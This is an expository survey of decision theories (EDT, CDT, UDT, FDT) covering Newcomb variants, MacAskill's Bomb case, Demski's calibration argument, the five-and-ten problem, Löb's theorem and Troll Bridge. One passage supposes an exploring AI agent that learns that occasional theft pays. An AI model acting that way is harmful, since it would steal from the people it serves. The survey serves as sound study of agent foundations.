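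Conditioning on a prediction can cost an EDT agent money even when nobody is rewarding a disposition. In a case that Meacham takes from Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it. Whichever announcement it hears, an EDT agent prefers to bet on the Red Sox, because it expects to win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. It therefore expects to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. An updateless EDT agent also bets on the Yankees, because it compares policies before it hears any announcement.

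### Philosophers who keep to the best plan

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that losses of this kind are no mark against a decision theory if an agent able to bind itself in advance would avoid them. Meacham replies that this amounts to saying the agent would do fine in some other situation. He then constructs a rule that gets the benefits of binding without the binding. Let CS be the proposition that the agent follows a particular comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem it might face. Let ic be the agent's initial probabilities and iu its initial utilities. The "cohesive expected utility" of the strategy, summed over possible worlds wᵢ, is

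CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

The colon stands for whichever kind of "if" one prefers, so the rule has an evidential and a causal version. The agent does whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem it faces. McAllister's formula for UDT1.1 has the same form, with M in place of ic, but Meacham's rule doesn't involve programs and source code as UDT does.

Edward McClennen's resolute chooser also sticks to the best plan, but it must have made the plan beforehand and have the will to carry it out. A cohesive agent needs neither, so it can follow the best plan even if it had never heard of Omega before walking into the room. Meacham anticipates the objection that an agent should act on its current probabilities, not its initial ones. He answers that if "should" means "would maximize current expected utility", the objection is circular. He is less sure what the initial probabilities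 are. Using a newborn's opinions seems arbitrary, so he prefers the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence, though these are hardly easier to specify than UDT's prior.

Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops a policy-based CDT, in which the agent evaluates policies by their causal effects and refuses to condition on its observations. Barnett's motive, like that of MacDermott and colleagues, is that others can copy an AI or read its code. Refusing to condition also lets an agent give assurances that others can rely on. Meacham's paper brings out a difficulty specific to the causal version. If Omega makes its prediction before the agent is born, nothing the agent does to bind itself can affect the prediction. A policy-based CDT agent leaves the small box only if its policy counts as a cause of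 the prediction, so the theory has to explain when a policy exists.

Ordinary intuition gives these theories some support. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT agents do. They argued instead that committing to one-boxing makes it likely that the million will be there, and many agreed that this reasoning also applies when the boxes are transparent.

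### Burning to death to save $100

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent certain of its circumstances and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. Leaving the small box violates this principle. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents a case called Bomb, in which violating it is far worse for the agent.

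An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if the agent takes that box. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have put no bomb in it. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor. MacAskill points out that an FDT agent takes Left, knowing the bomb is there.

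The predictor works by simulating the agent, but the original wording leaves open what the simulated agent sees, which a commenter asked about. If it sees an empty Left box, it takes Left. A real agent that sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and even UDT recommends Right. The conflict arises only if the predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) restates the case in that form.

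In that form, a policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking Left is free but carries one chance in 10²⁴ of burning to death. Left is the better policy as long as the agent values avoiding that death at less than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶, which is about a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. People accept far greater risks of death to save much less than $100, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop. Left is therefore an excellent bet by the prior, and the agent looking at the bomb is like a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost.

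The comparison fails on the point that matters most to MacAskill, because a gambler who has lost cannot get the stake back, whereas this agent can still pay $100 and live. Someone who cares only about the person now standing in front of the bomb has every reason to pay. That preference is indexical, and UDT's utility function cannot represent it. Bomb is therefore a strong objection to UDT as advice for humans, most of whom have such preferences. It has less force against UDT for an artificial agent whose designers gave it a utility function over whole histories.

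MacAskill also doubts that expected utility by the prior is a sensible standard. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. By his prior, he argues, he should order avocado. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher and a defender of UDT, answers in the comments that a policy can respond to what the agent learns. By the same prior, "order whichever you turn out to like" has higher expected utility than "always order avocado". This reply succeeds, for the same reason that Dai's program handles the urn case correctly without updating.

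### How to keep score

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) published his referee report on a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He had recommended major revisions, and the journal rejected the paper. He finds FDT's recommendation in transparent Newcomb "insane", but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. More usefully, he disputes how Yudkowsky and Soares measure a theory's success. They claim that FDT agents get more utility in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma. A causal decision theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair by this standard, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz would rather test a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and by that test a selfish CDT agent usually does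 better than an FDT agent.

Success also depends on who hands out the rewards. In a variant that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, the demon favours agents disposed to take two boxes. Suppose an agent might meet either Omega or this second demon, and both predict perfectly. The second demon gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes from Omega. Leaving Omega's small box is then the better policy only if the prior probability of meeting the second demon is below about one half.

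In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man observes that he exists. He knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing even in misery. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably not exist, so he follows FDT, has children and is miserable. The case has the same structure as transparent Newcomb, but outcomes are harder to compare than bank balances because the agents who supposedly did worse were never born.

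Several other objections in the two critiques apply to FDT but not to updatelessness. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. She isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent should apparently treat her prediction as a mere correlation and two-box. He also describes two calculators that differ only in where they print minus signs, and argues that whether they run the same algorithm depends only on how we read the symbols. Schwarz objects that FDT agents must suppose that a mathematical function returns something it does not return, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. He suggests they instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which could be true. This change brings FDT close to Meacham's theory and removes much of the mathematical trouble, but it does not resolve the bomb objection.

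Schwarz suggests a different remedy for agents who do badly at blackmail and prisoner's dilemmas: change what they want. A CDT agent that cares about its twin will cooperate, and a proud one will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both boxes from Omega, but Schwarz thinks situations like that practically never arise in a world like ours. That is a fair claim about human life, but it is less safe to assume for programs that others can copy and run.

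### Two questions, or one?

MacAskill proposes a view he calls global CDT that keeps most of what attracts people to FDT. It evaluates anything, including acts, rules and characters, by the expected utility it causes. Taking both boxes can then be the right act even though the right sort of agent to be is one that leaves the small box. He compares this to the difference between the rule that defines winning at chess and the maxims that help people win. He expects the right thing to program into an AI to be messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on the AI's circumstances and computing power.

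In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Wyeth distinguishes three kinds of theory. Action theory is about finding the best act, and it treats the decision-maker as separate from the world. It includes CDT and the theory behind reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. Policy theory is about finding the best policy when the environment may know something about that policy. It includes FDT and one way of extending EDT to sequences of choices. Agent theory is about what machine to build, given that the machine is part of the world and runs on limited hardware. It has no general solution yet. Wyeth concludes that much of the dispute between CDT and EDT mixes these levels, and that a designer whose world contained many Omegas should build an agent that one-boxes. Schwarz also accepts that an engineer should consider the effects of an agent's dispositions.

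So there is wide agreement about what to build for a world full of Omegas, but the remaining disagreement is about more than the word "right". *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* objects to global CDT on the grounds that dispositions and rules cover only the situations an agent foresaw when it formed them. An updateless agent in a new situation can still work out what it would have been good to commit to.

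### Demski's reply

Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, argues that acts and policies belong to the same subject. The argument starts with what a decision problem is. On one common picture, the theorist is an adviser who hears what a client believes, wants and can do, and then names the best option. Demski calls this bundle a decision-point, and a function from decision-points to actions a decision procedure. A decision problem is a function, possibly random, that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, meaning a full record of what happened. The world it returns can depend on the procedure's outputs at several decision-points, but not on the procedure's source code.

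Transparent Newcomb, written as such a function, has three steps:

1. Ask the procedure what it does on seeing the large box full.
2. If it leaves the small box, fill the large one with probability 99%. Otherwise fill it with probability 1%.
3. Ask the procedure what it does given what is really in the large box, and pay out.

Given a UDT procedure, this function returns worlds with an average payoff of $990,010. Given CDT or EDT, the average is $11,000.

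Demski wants the larger notion because some stories become inconsistent when a particular agent is put into them. In the Smoking Lesion, a relative of the chewing-gum problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking is harmless. Suppose half the population has the lesion, including 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers. If everyone in the story is a CDT agent, they all smoke, with or without the lesion, so 50% of smokers have it and there are no abstainers. A CDT agent that knows how it decides must either disbelieve the statistics or deny that they apply to it. An adviser would never notice this problem, because the client's beliefs and options contain no contradiction.

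To rule out such cases, Demski requires an agent's beliefs to fit the world its own procedure helps produce. There are two ways to make this requirement precise. Let P be the probability distribution over worlds that the problem yields for a given procedure.

*Observation calibration* requires that whenever the procedure is consulted with an observation o, the beliefs supplied to it equal P(· | o), unless o has probability zero. The Smoking Lesion fails this test for CDT, but Transparent Newcomb passes it, because whenever a real agent sees a full box, the box is full.

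*Subjective-state calibration* counts every time the agent is consulted, including in Omega's hypotheticals. When Omega asks what a CDT agent would do on seeing a full box, the agent in the hypothetical is certain that the box is full, but 99 times out of 100 the real box is empty. To be calibrated in this sense, the agent may believe only that the box *appears* to be full, and it must assign the right probability to existing only in Omega's prediction.

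A CDT agent with that more modest belief leaves the small box. Let q be the probability it assigns to being in the hypothetical, and suppose Omega predicts perfectly. If the agent is in the hypothetical, leaving the small box causes its real counterpart to get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If it is real, leaving the small box costs it $1,000. Leaving is better when 999,000q > 1,000(1 − q), which means q exceeds one in a thousand. The same loophole led CDT to pay in counterfactual mugging.

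Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far the loophole extends. They prove that if the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, CDT permits the policy that is best by the prior under some assignment of beliefs about being a simulation. CDT may also permit other policies, and if the predictor's behaviour changes abruptly, in some cases no reasonable assignment works. Even in simple cases, the right assignment depends on the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. For example, if a predictor is 75% accurate because it simulates the agent half the time and otherwise guesses at random, the agent's probability of being the simulation is 1/4 on the halfer view and 1/3 on the thirder view.

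Demski counts this dependence on anthropics against subjective-state calibration. Oddly, subjective-state calibration also changes what the agent must believe if Omega imagines the agent in front of a full box and does nothing with the result, whereas observation calibration does not. Demski prefers observation calibration mainly because it is more general. Essentially any problem that passes the stricter subjective-state test can be recast as one that passes the observation test, while the reverse seems to require weaker predictors, though Demski is open to the possibility that the two are equally expressive. If one accepts observation calibration and grades procedures by their average payoff, UDT is optimal, and one can no longer defend taking both boxes by replying "you are answering a different question".

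The weak step is grading the agent's choice at a full box by an average that includes the empty ones. The Smoking Lesion gives a good reason to specify how an agent gets into a problem, but not to grade its choice this way. With a 99% accurate predictor, one CDT agent in a hundred faces a full box, with true beliefs, and leaves with $1,000 more than a UDT agent in the same position. Calibration gives no grounds for dismissing that agent. Schwarz could accept Demski's definition of a decision problem and still judge each act by what the agent knows when it acts.

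A perfect predictor would help Demski's argument, because then no agent that takes both boxes ever sees the large box full. Demski generally regards it as a good sign when a procedure cannot be put into a bad situation. Contrary to Demski, one commenter finds the Smoking Lesion well defined, because a person can feel the urge to smoke and resist it, and thinks that transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor makes no sense. The philosopher David Lewis rejected requirements like calibration because he thought decision theory should also advise agents who lack self-knowledge. Demski answers that a designer doesn't build in flaws on purpose, but grants that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances. On this account, calibration takes the place of a theory of how agents learn.

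Demski's remaining argument addresses the grading more directly. An agent in the wild is a large collection of parts that serve common purposes. For example, a shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. An agent's decisions should fit together in the same way, so good advice should not put them in conflict. One test for conflict is whether some other procedure would be better as judged from every decision-point involved in the problem. By this test, the decisions of the selfish copies who press their buttons and lose $20 each are in conflict.

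An agent in front of a full box is a harder case. It prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, so a switch to leaving the small box is not an improvement for every decision-point. We can call taking both boxes a mistake only if we also assume that the agent cares about how it would have fared had the box been empty. Demski accepts this. If an agent treats the way Omega's coin landed as part of what it values, it may refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without any conflict between its decisions. Demski also has a bargaining proposal for agents that are unsure what they value. The argument from shared purpose therefore supports UDT for an agent with one fixed utility function over all the branches, but leaves the question open for other agents.

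Demski also concedes a disadvantage specific to UDT. It defines an optimal procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but not a single procedure that is optimal for all of them. The problem gives the procedure a decision-point containing the agent's updated beliefs, but UDT also needs the prior. CDT and EDT don't need the prior, although CDT needs causal information. With No-mega, or the demon of Newcomb's Revenge, two agents could see the same box and hold the same current beliefs, yet need to act differently because they started from different priors. This matters little for an agent whose design already includes a prior. It matters more for an agent that may revise the concepts it uses to describe the world, which Demski considers important for trust between humans and AIs. One possible fix is to store the prior alongside the current beliefs.

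### Where academic philosophy stands

Academic philosophers have published ideas in this family but have mostly not adopted them. Meacham's theory appeared in *Philosophical Studies* a year after Dai's post. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals, but described EDT and CDT as the leading contenders. Fusco (2023), in *Noûs*, still introduced EDT as CDT's main rival. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, a critic, claims that no academic decision theorists accept FDT. An earlier version had counted Levinstein, which the blogger corrected.

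*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*, published nine days later, describes the debate as an impasse and suggests that UDT's supporters call their subject "commitment theory" instead of decision theory. Commitment theory would study what commitments an agent should make and then honour out of loyalty to its past self. A commitment theorist would leave the small box, and even take the bomb, while agreeing with Schwarz that doing so is irrational.

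## The five-and-ten problem: agents that reason by proof

Dai's algorithms need a "mathematical intuition" that works out how the world would go if the agent's program returned a given output. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, tried using formal proof for this. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the world is a computer program that takes no input and returns a utility. Somewhere inside, it calls the agent, a smaller program that has the source code of both. Nothing is random or hidden. The agent searches, up to some maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form

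"if the agent returns a, then the world returns u"

and returns the action with the highest u it has found.

In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent once to fill the opaque box and once to hand over the boxes. The agent can prove from those few lines that one-boxing returns 1,000,000 and two-boxing returns 1,000, so it one-boxes. Nobody has to tell it which part of the program is Omega's prediction. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* points out that this kind of control is unusual because the world program has no parameters. Its code alone fixes its output, and the agent influences that output only by being part of the code.

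Because the agent is deterministic, all but one of its "if" statements have a false premise. In standard logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, whatever q is. So if the agent in fact one-boxes, it is true that if it two-boxes the world returns 1,000, and also true that if it two-boxes the world returns 42. An agent that relies on such statements has to tell the informative ones from the empty ones.

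### How a correct proof leads to the wrong bill

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the agent this program:

1. Search for a long time for a proof of "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the five.
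3. Otherwise, take the ten.

One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the five. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs do. Write □P for "PA proves P". If PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. In symbols:

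□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P, which says that P is true if PA proves it, only when PA also proves P. If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that PA is consistent. PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Let A be the agent's action, U its payoff, and P the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

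1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so the agent takes the five.
3. The world returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A = 10" is false, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true, as is any other statement with that premise.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can prove this, because steps 1 to 4 use only the source code of the two programs.
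6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Nothing contradicts the proof, because P is true. The agent could also prove that taking the ten yields $10, but the two results together imply only that it does not take the ten, which is correct. Experience can't correct the agent either, because it never takes the ten and so never sees what happens. Researchers call a proof like this spurious.

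*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to step 2, the step most open to question, on the grounds that "provable" does not mean "found by this agent's search" and that the agent seems hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) answers part of this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The hard-coding objection is partly right, since Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having the agent take the five when it finds a proof. If the agent instead took the ten when it found a proof and the five by default, the same argument would lead it to the ten.

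Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that the argument requires the agent to know something about the order of its own search, for instance that it would find "the ten yields $0" before "the ten yields $10". Without some such asymmetry, it could prove both that it takes the five and that it takes the ten. But every search has some order, and people who write theorem provers don't usually consider which decisions that order will lead to.

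Looking for short proofs first works in the simplest case, because proving that the ten yields $10 takes only a few lines. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows why it does not work in general. Suppose the world runs a long computation before paying out the $10. A proof that the ten yields $10 must work through that computation, so a spurious proof in favor of the five may be shorter because it can skip it. The post also describes an agent that acts on any valid proof it receives, and a helper program that feeds it a valid proof that the five is best. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that it makes no difference whether the agent finds the proof itself or an adversary supplies it.

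The problem comes from comparing actions. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, considers a satisficer, an agent that takes an action once it has proved that the action yields at least some fixed amount. The agent relies only on a statement about the action it actually takes, so the premise that it takes that action is true and the statement cannot be vacuously true. It takes the ten if the threshold is $7 but may take either bill if the threshold is $4, so whoever sets the threshold must already know roughly how well the agent can do. An agent that departs from a default action only when it proves that another is better is still vulnerable, because it has to compare actions.

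### Repairs and their costs

Nesov's remedy was to have the agent first look for a proof that it will not take some action, and take that action immediately if it finds one. This rule became known as "playing chicken with the universe". If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent never finds such a proof, because acting on it would make the theorem false. The rule also prevents the spurious proof. If PA proved that taking the ten yields $0, it would also prove that the agent does not take the ten, because it already proves that taking the ten yields $10. The agent would then take the ten, and PA would have proved something false.

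*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) adds an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. The agent can check whether a statement is provable by using the device on a program that searches all possible proofs and stops if it finds one of that statement, so it no longer needs an arbitrary limit on its search. It plays chicken, finds a provable payoff for each action, and takes the action with the highest payoff. If PA proves that some action is optimal, the agent takes it. This covers Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma. If some action has no provable payoff, as often happens when players have different programs or different payoffs, the algorithm doesn't specify what the agent does.

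No computer can contain a halting oracle, so this defines a good decision but doesn't provide a way to make one. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* adds that the last step assumes the agent can tell which of two utilities is larger, which fails for arbitrary real numbers. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself, and it is not clear that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. This uncertainty is a concern because an updateless agent is supposed to be reflectively consistent.

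Still, the rule is hard to avoid. Benson-Tilsen studies an agent with an oracle that goes down a fixed list of possible payoffs for each action and records the first one it can prove. A false payoff is provable only if PA proves that the agent won't take the action, and then every payoff is provable, including the first on the list. So the agent always records either the true payoff or the first one listed. If the list for the ten begins with $0 and the list for the five begins with $5, the agent takes the five, by Löb's theorem. Suppose instead that every list begins with a dummy entry that ranks above any real payoff. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take an action, the agent would record the dummy entry for that action and therefore take it, which is another form of playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen proves that the agent is guaranteed to choose the best action only if every list starts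 with such an entry or with the highest possible payoff.

The theorem covers worlds where the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, not on the program that chose it, and where PA can prove the true payoff of every action.

Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) does not need the oracle. The agent first finds a proof of some payoff for each action. If the longest of these proofs has length L, the agent then searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. A spurious proof therefore defeats itself if an honest proof of a different payoff for the same action lies within that range. An ordinary computer could run this in principle, but even if L is only 100 symbols, the second search covers proofs of up to 10^100 symbols. The method fails if honest proofs are more than exponentially longer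 than spurious ones. The guarantee also depends on how the world program is written, and may not hold if the program is rewritten in a way that leaves the payoffs unchanged. Slepnev accepts this dependence because two programs without inputs are logically equivalent if they return the same value, and nobody wants a decision theory that treats all such worlds alike.

Modal logic avoids many of these details. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that can read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove certain statements. It uses Gödel–Löb provability logic, which has rules for reasoning about □ directly. An algorithm can decide whether any given formula of this logic is a theorem, so one can compute what such agents do without an oracle or an enormous search. Modal UDT is an updateless agent of this kind. It goes through the possible outcomes from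 best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. Starting from the best outcome serves the same purpose as the chicken rule.

Soares and Fallenstein apply the same algorithm, with a halting oracle, to whole policies. In their example, an extortionist can release a virus that will cost a wealthy program $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The extortionist releases the virus only after predicting from the program's source code that the program would pay. The best outcome for the program is to lose nothing. The algorithm finds a proof that a policy of refusing leads to this outcome, but no proof that a policy of paying does, so it refuses.

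Modal UDT fails on a slightly modified five-and-ten problem. Taking the five still pays $5. Taking the ten pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. PA does not prove falsehoods, so an agent that takes the ten will get $10. But modal UDT takes the ten only if it proves that doing so yields $10, which here means proving "if PA proves that I won't take the ten, then I won't". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves that the agent won't take the ten. The agent would therefore take the ten only if PA had proved that it wouldn't, which is impossible because PA proves no falsehoods, so it takes the five. This world fails Benson-Tilsen's second condition, because it is true but unprovable that taking the ten yields $10.

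One could also change the logic. Löb's theorem follows from three rules about provability and the possibility of self-referential sentences, so a logic that avoids the theorem but keeps those sentences must weaken at least one of the rules, though each looks harmless. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referential sentences, and offers two replacements that avoid the theorem. Such a logic could be used for an agent's beliefs, but it would not change what PA proves about a program that searches for proofs in PA.

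### From proofs to probabilities

Real agents are rarely certain of anything, but reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs does not remove the problem. Instead of proving "if I take the ten, I get y", the agent would compute the expected value of U given that it takes the ten. The probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), and ordinary probability theory assigns probability one to every logical truth. An agent that knows its own code therefore assigns probability zero to any action it does not take, and the formula becomes 0/0 for that action. Soares and Fallenstein raise this objection to EDT, and it applies equally to an updateless agent that conditions on its own policy.

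A little uncertainty makes the formula usable, but the agent can still choose badly. Suppose it takes the ten only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and such damage costs $1,000. It then expects $10 − $1,000 = −$990 given that it takes the ten, and $5 given that it takes the five, so it takes the five. Its estimates are accurate, because only damaged agents take the ten.

Exploration is a better source of data. The agent occasionally takes each action, at moments it cannot predict, and learns what happens. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a probabilistic variant of playing chicken, in which the agent does something else whenever it becomes too confident of what it will do. But an action taken unpredictably may have different consequences from the same action taken as a habit. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code.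 A rare random theft might do the agent no harm, so it would learn that stealing is worthwhile. If it then stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, shows that the Löbian argument also applies to an agent that assigns probability one to whatever PA proves and takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility. The agent's utility U is 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays where it is. If it crosses because its reasoning is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and U is −10. To avoid dividing by zero, the agent also plays chicken by crossing if it assigns probability zero to crossing. The troll treats crossing for this reason as the sign of inconsistency. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then U = −10".

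1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Then the agent is certain of P. If it gives crossing any positive probability, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it stays.
3. So if it crosses, it must have assigned crossing a probability of zero.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true, and PA can prove this from the source code.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and the agent stays where it is.

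If the agent had crossed simply because it expected to gain, the bridge would have held. The agent's own refusal is the only reason that crossing would mean it was broken. Its reasoning can still be made to sound sane: "I would cross only if I were broken, and the troll punishes broken agents." *Troll Bridge* compares the case to the Smoking Lesion, with inconsistency in place of the lesion. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be evidence that its own logic is inconsistent, although crossing can't make arithmetic inconsistent.

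Real agents do not know everything that PA proves. If the agent trusts only proofs it has found, "provable" must mean "provable within the agent's limits", and the argument needs a bounded form of Löb's theorem. An agent that treats logic loosely may avoid the problem. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski finds this worrying, because improving the agent's logic would then make its decisions much worse. One can also rewrite the problem for an agent that learns by exploring, so that the troll punishes every crossing that is exploratory or lacks support from experience. No agent can then gain by crossing, so the rewritten problem no longer shows that not crossing is a mistake.

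Agents that use logical inductors, which learn to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, have a related problem. As Garrabrant explains in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a trader inside the inductor can bet that an action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bet again.

### What is a logical counterfactual?

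All these agents need a way to evaluate "if this program returned something else". Philosophers call such a statement a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose premise could not have been true. On the orthodox account, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which its premise holds. An impossible premise holds in no possible world, so "semantic orthodoxy makes all counterpossibles true", as Williamson writes in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. This account would not help the agent choose a bill, because it would be true both that the agent would get $0 by taking the ten and that it would get $10.

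Mathematicians seem to use counterpossibles that are not trivially true. For example, computability textbooks cover what else one could compute if one could solve a problem that no program can solve, and some problems would remain unsolvable even then. Some logicians therefore allow impossible worlds, as Daniel Nolan did in 1997. Formal work on counterpossibles continues, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). An agent would still need to know which impossible world is relevant.

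Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could settle this: if "a leads to u" has a much shorter proof than the alternatives, then u is what would really follow from a. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 yields 10. Since PA is consistent, action 1 intuitively would yield 10. But PA has a short proof that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. If the agent took action 1, PA would prove that action 1 yields 10, because the agent requires that proof, and would also prove that the agent takes action 1, because PA can verify the output of a program that halts. PA would then prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent, so action 1 would yield 0. The chicken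 rule does not help, because PA cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1, so the counterfactual is wrong even though its proof is not vacuous.

Another approach, which FDT requires, is to draw a graph of which computations depend on which, then change the output of the agent's algorithm and trace the effects. Soares and Fallenstein find it hard to say where the graph would come from. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm in someone else's machine, perhaps obfuscated or written in another programming language. It would also need to represent an opponent whose action matches its own 80% of the time, and other agents that act on a rough model of it without containing its code.

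Slepnev hoped in 2010 that proof search might one day make a separate theory of counterfactuals unnecessary. The best-first agent lends this some support, because it chooses well without defining what would have happened otherwise. But it does so only because it is evaluating itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same algorithm to a program that always returns "Low", where High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. PA proves that the program never returns Med, so it also proves that returning Med would yield 3, and the algorithm may name Med as the program's best option. Perhaps this doesn't matter, since a program that always returns "Low" is hardly an agent and there may be no fact about what it "could" have done, but this defense requires an account of which programs do have options.

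A more modest way to avoid the question is to let each decision problem specify what depends on the agent. Demski's *Understanding Trust* does this by leaving time and causality out of the general formalism. This works for a theorist who compares agents from outside. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who can swap one agent for another has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the difficulty. An agent inside the world has to make that separation itself. Demski and Garrabrant accept that counterfactuals may be subjective, something agents invent, but people do manage to take the $10, and nobody can yet say exactly how.

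A satisfactory definition would therefore have to reject "the ten yields $0" even when that statement is true and provable. It would have to specify how everything else that depends on the agent's algorithm, including copies and imperfect predictors, changes with the agent's choice, without letting that choice affect whether arithmetic is consistent. An agent using the definition should not make worse decisions when it gets better at logic. Benson-Tilsen, like Soares and Fallenstein, hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help, since an agent that has not yet worked out its own action can still consider the alternatives. Troll Bridge is evidence that such a theory would not be enough by itself, because the agent there is uncertain whether it will cross and still makes the wrong choice.

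## Coins made of mathematics and predictors that think less

Under UDT, an agent judges policies by its prior. When Omega tosses a coin, the prior is easy to identify because it is whatever the agent believed before the toss. In logical counterfactual mugging, Omega replaces the coin with the parity of the trillionth digit of π. It asks for the $100 if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even, it pays the $10,000 to agents it predicts would have paid. Omega can have the agent name a random position before explaining the game, to show that it did not pick a digit it knew to be odd.

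Let q be the probability the agent gives to an even digit. In dollars, a policy of paying is then worth

10,000q − 100(1 − q) = 10,100q − 100

which is positive whenever q is above 1/101, or about 1%. An agent that has not worked out the digit sets q to one half, values the policy at $4,950 and pays. An agent that has found the digit to be odd sets q to zero, values the policy at −$100 and refuses.

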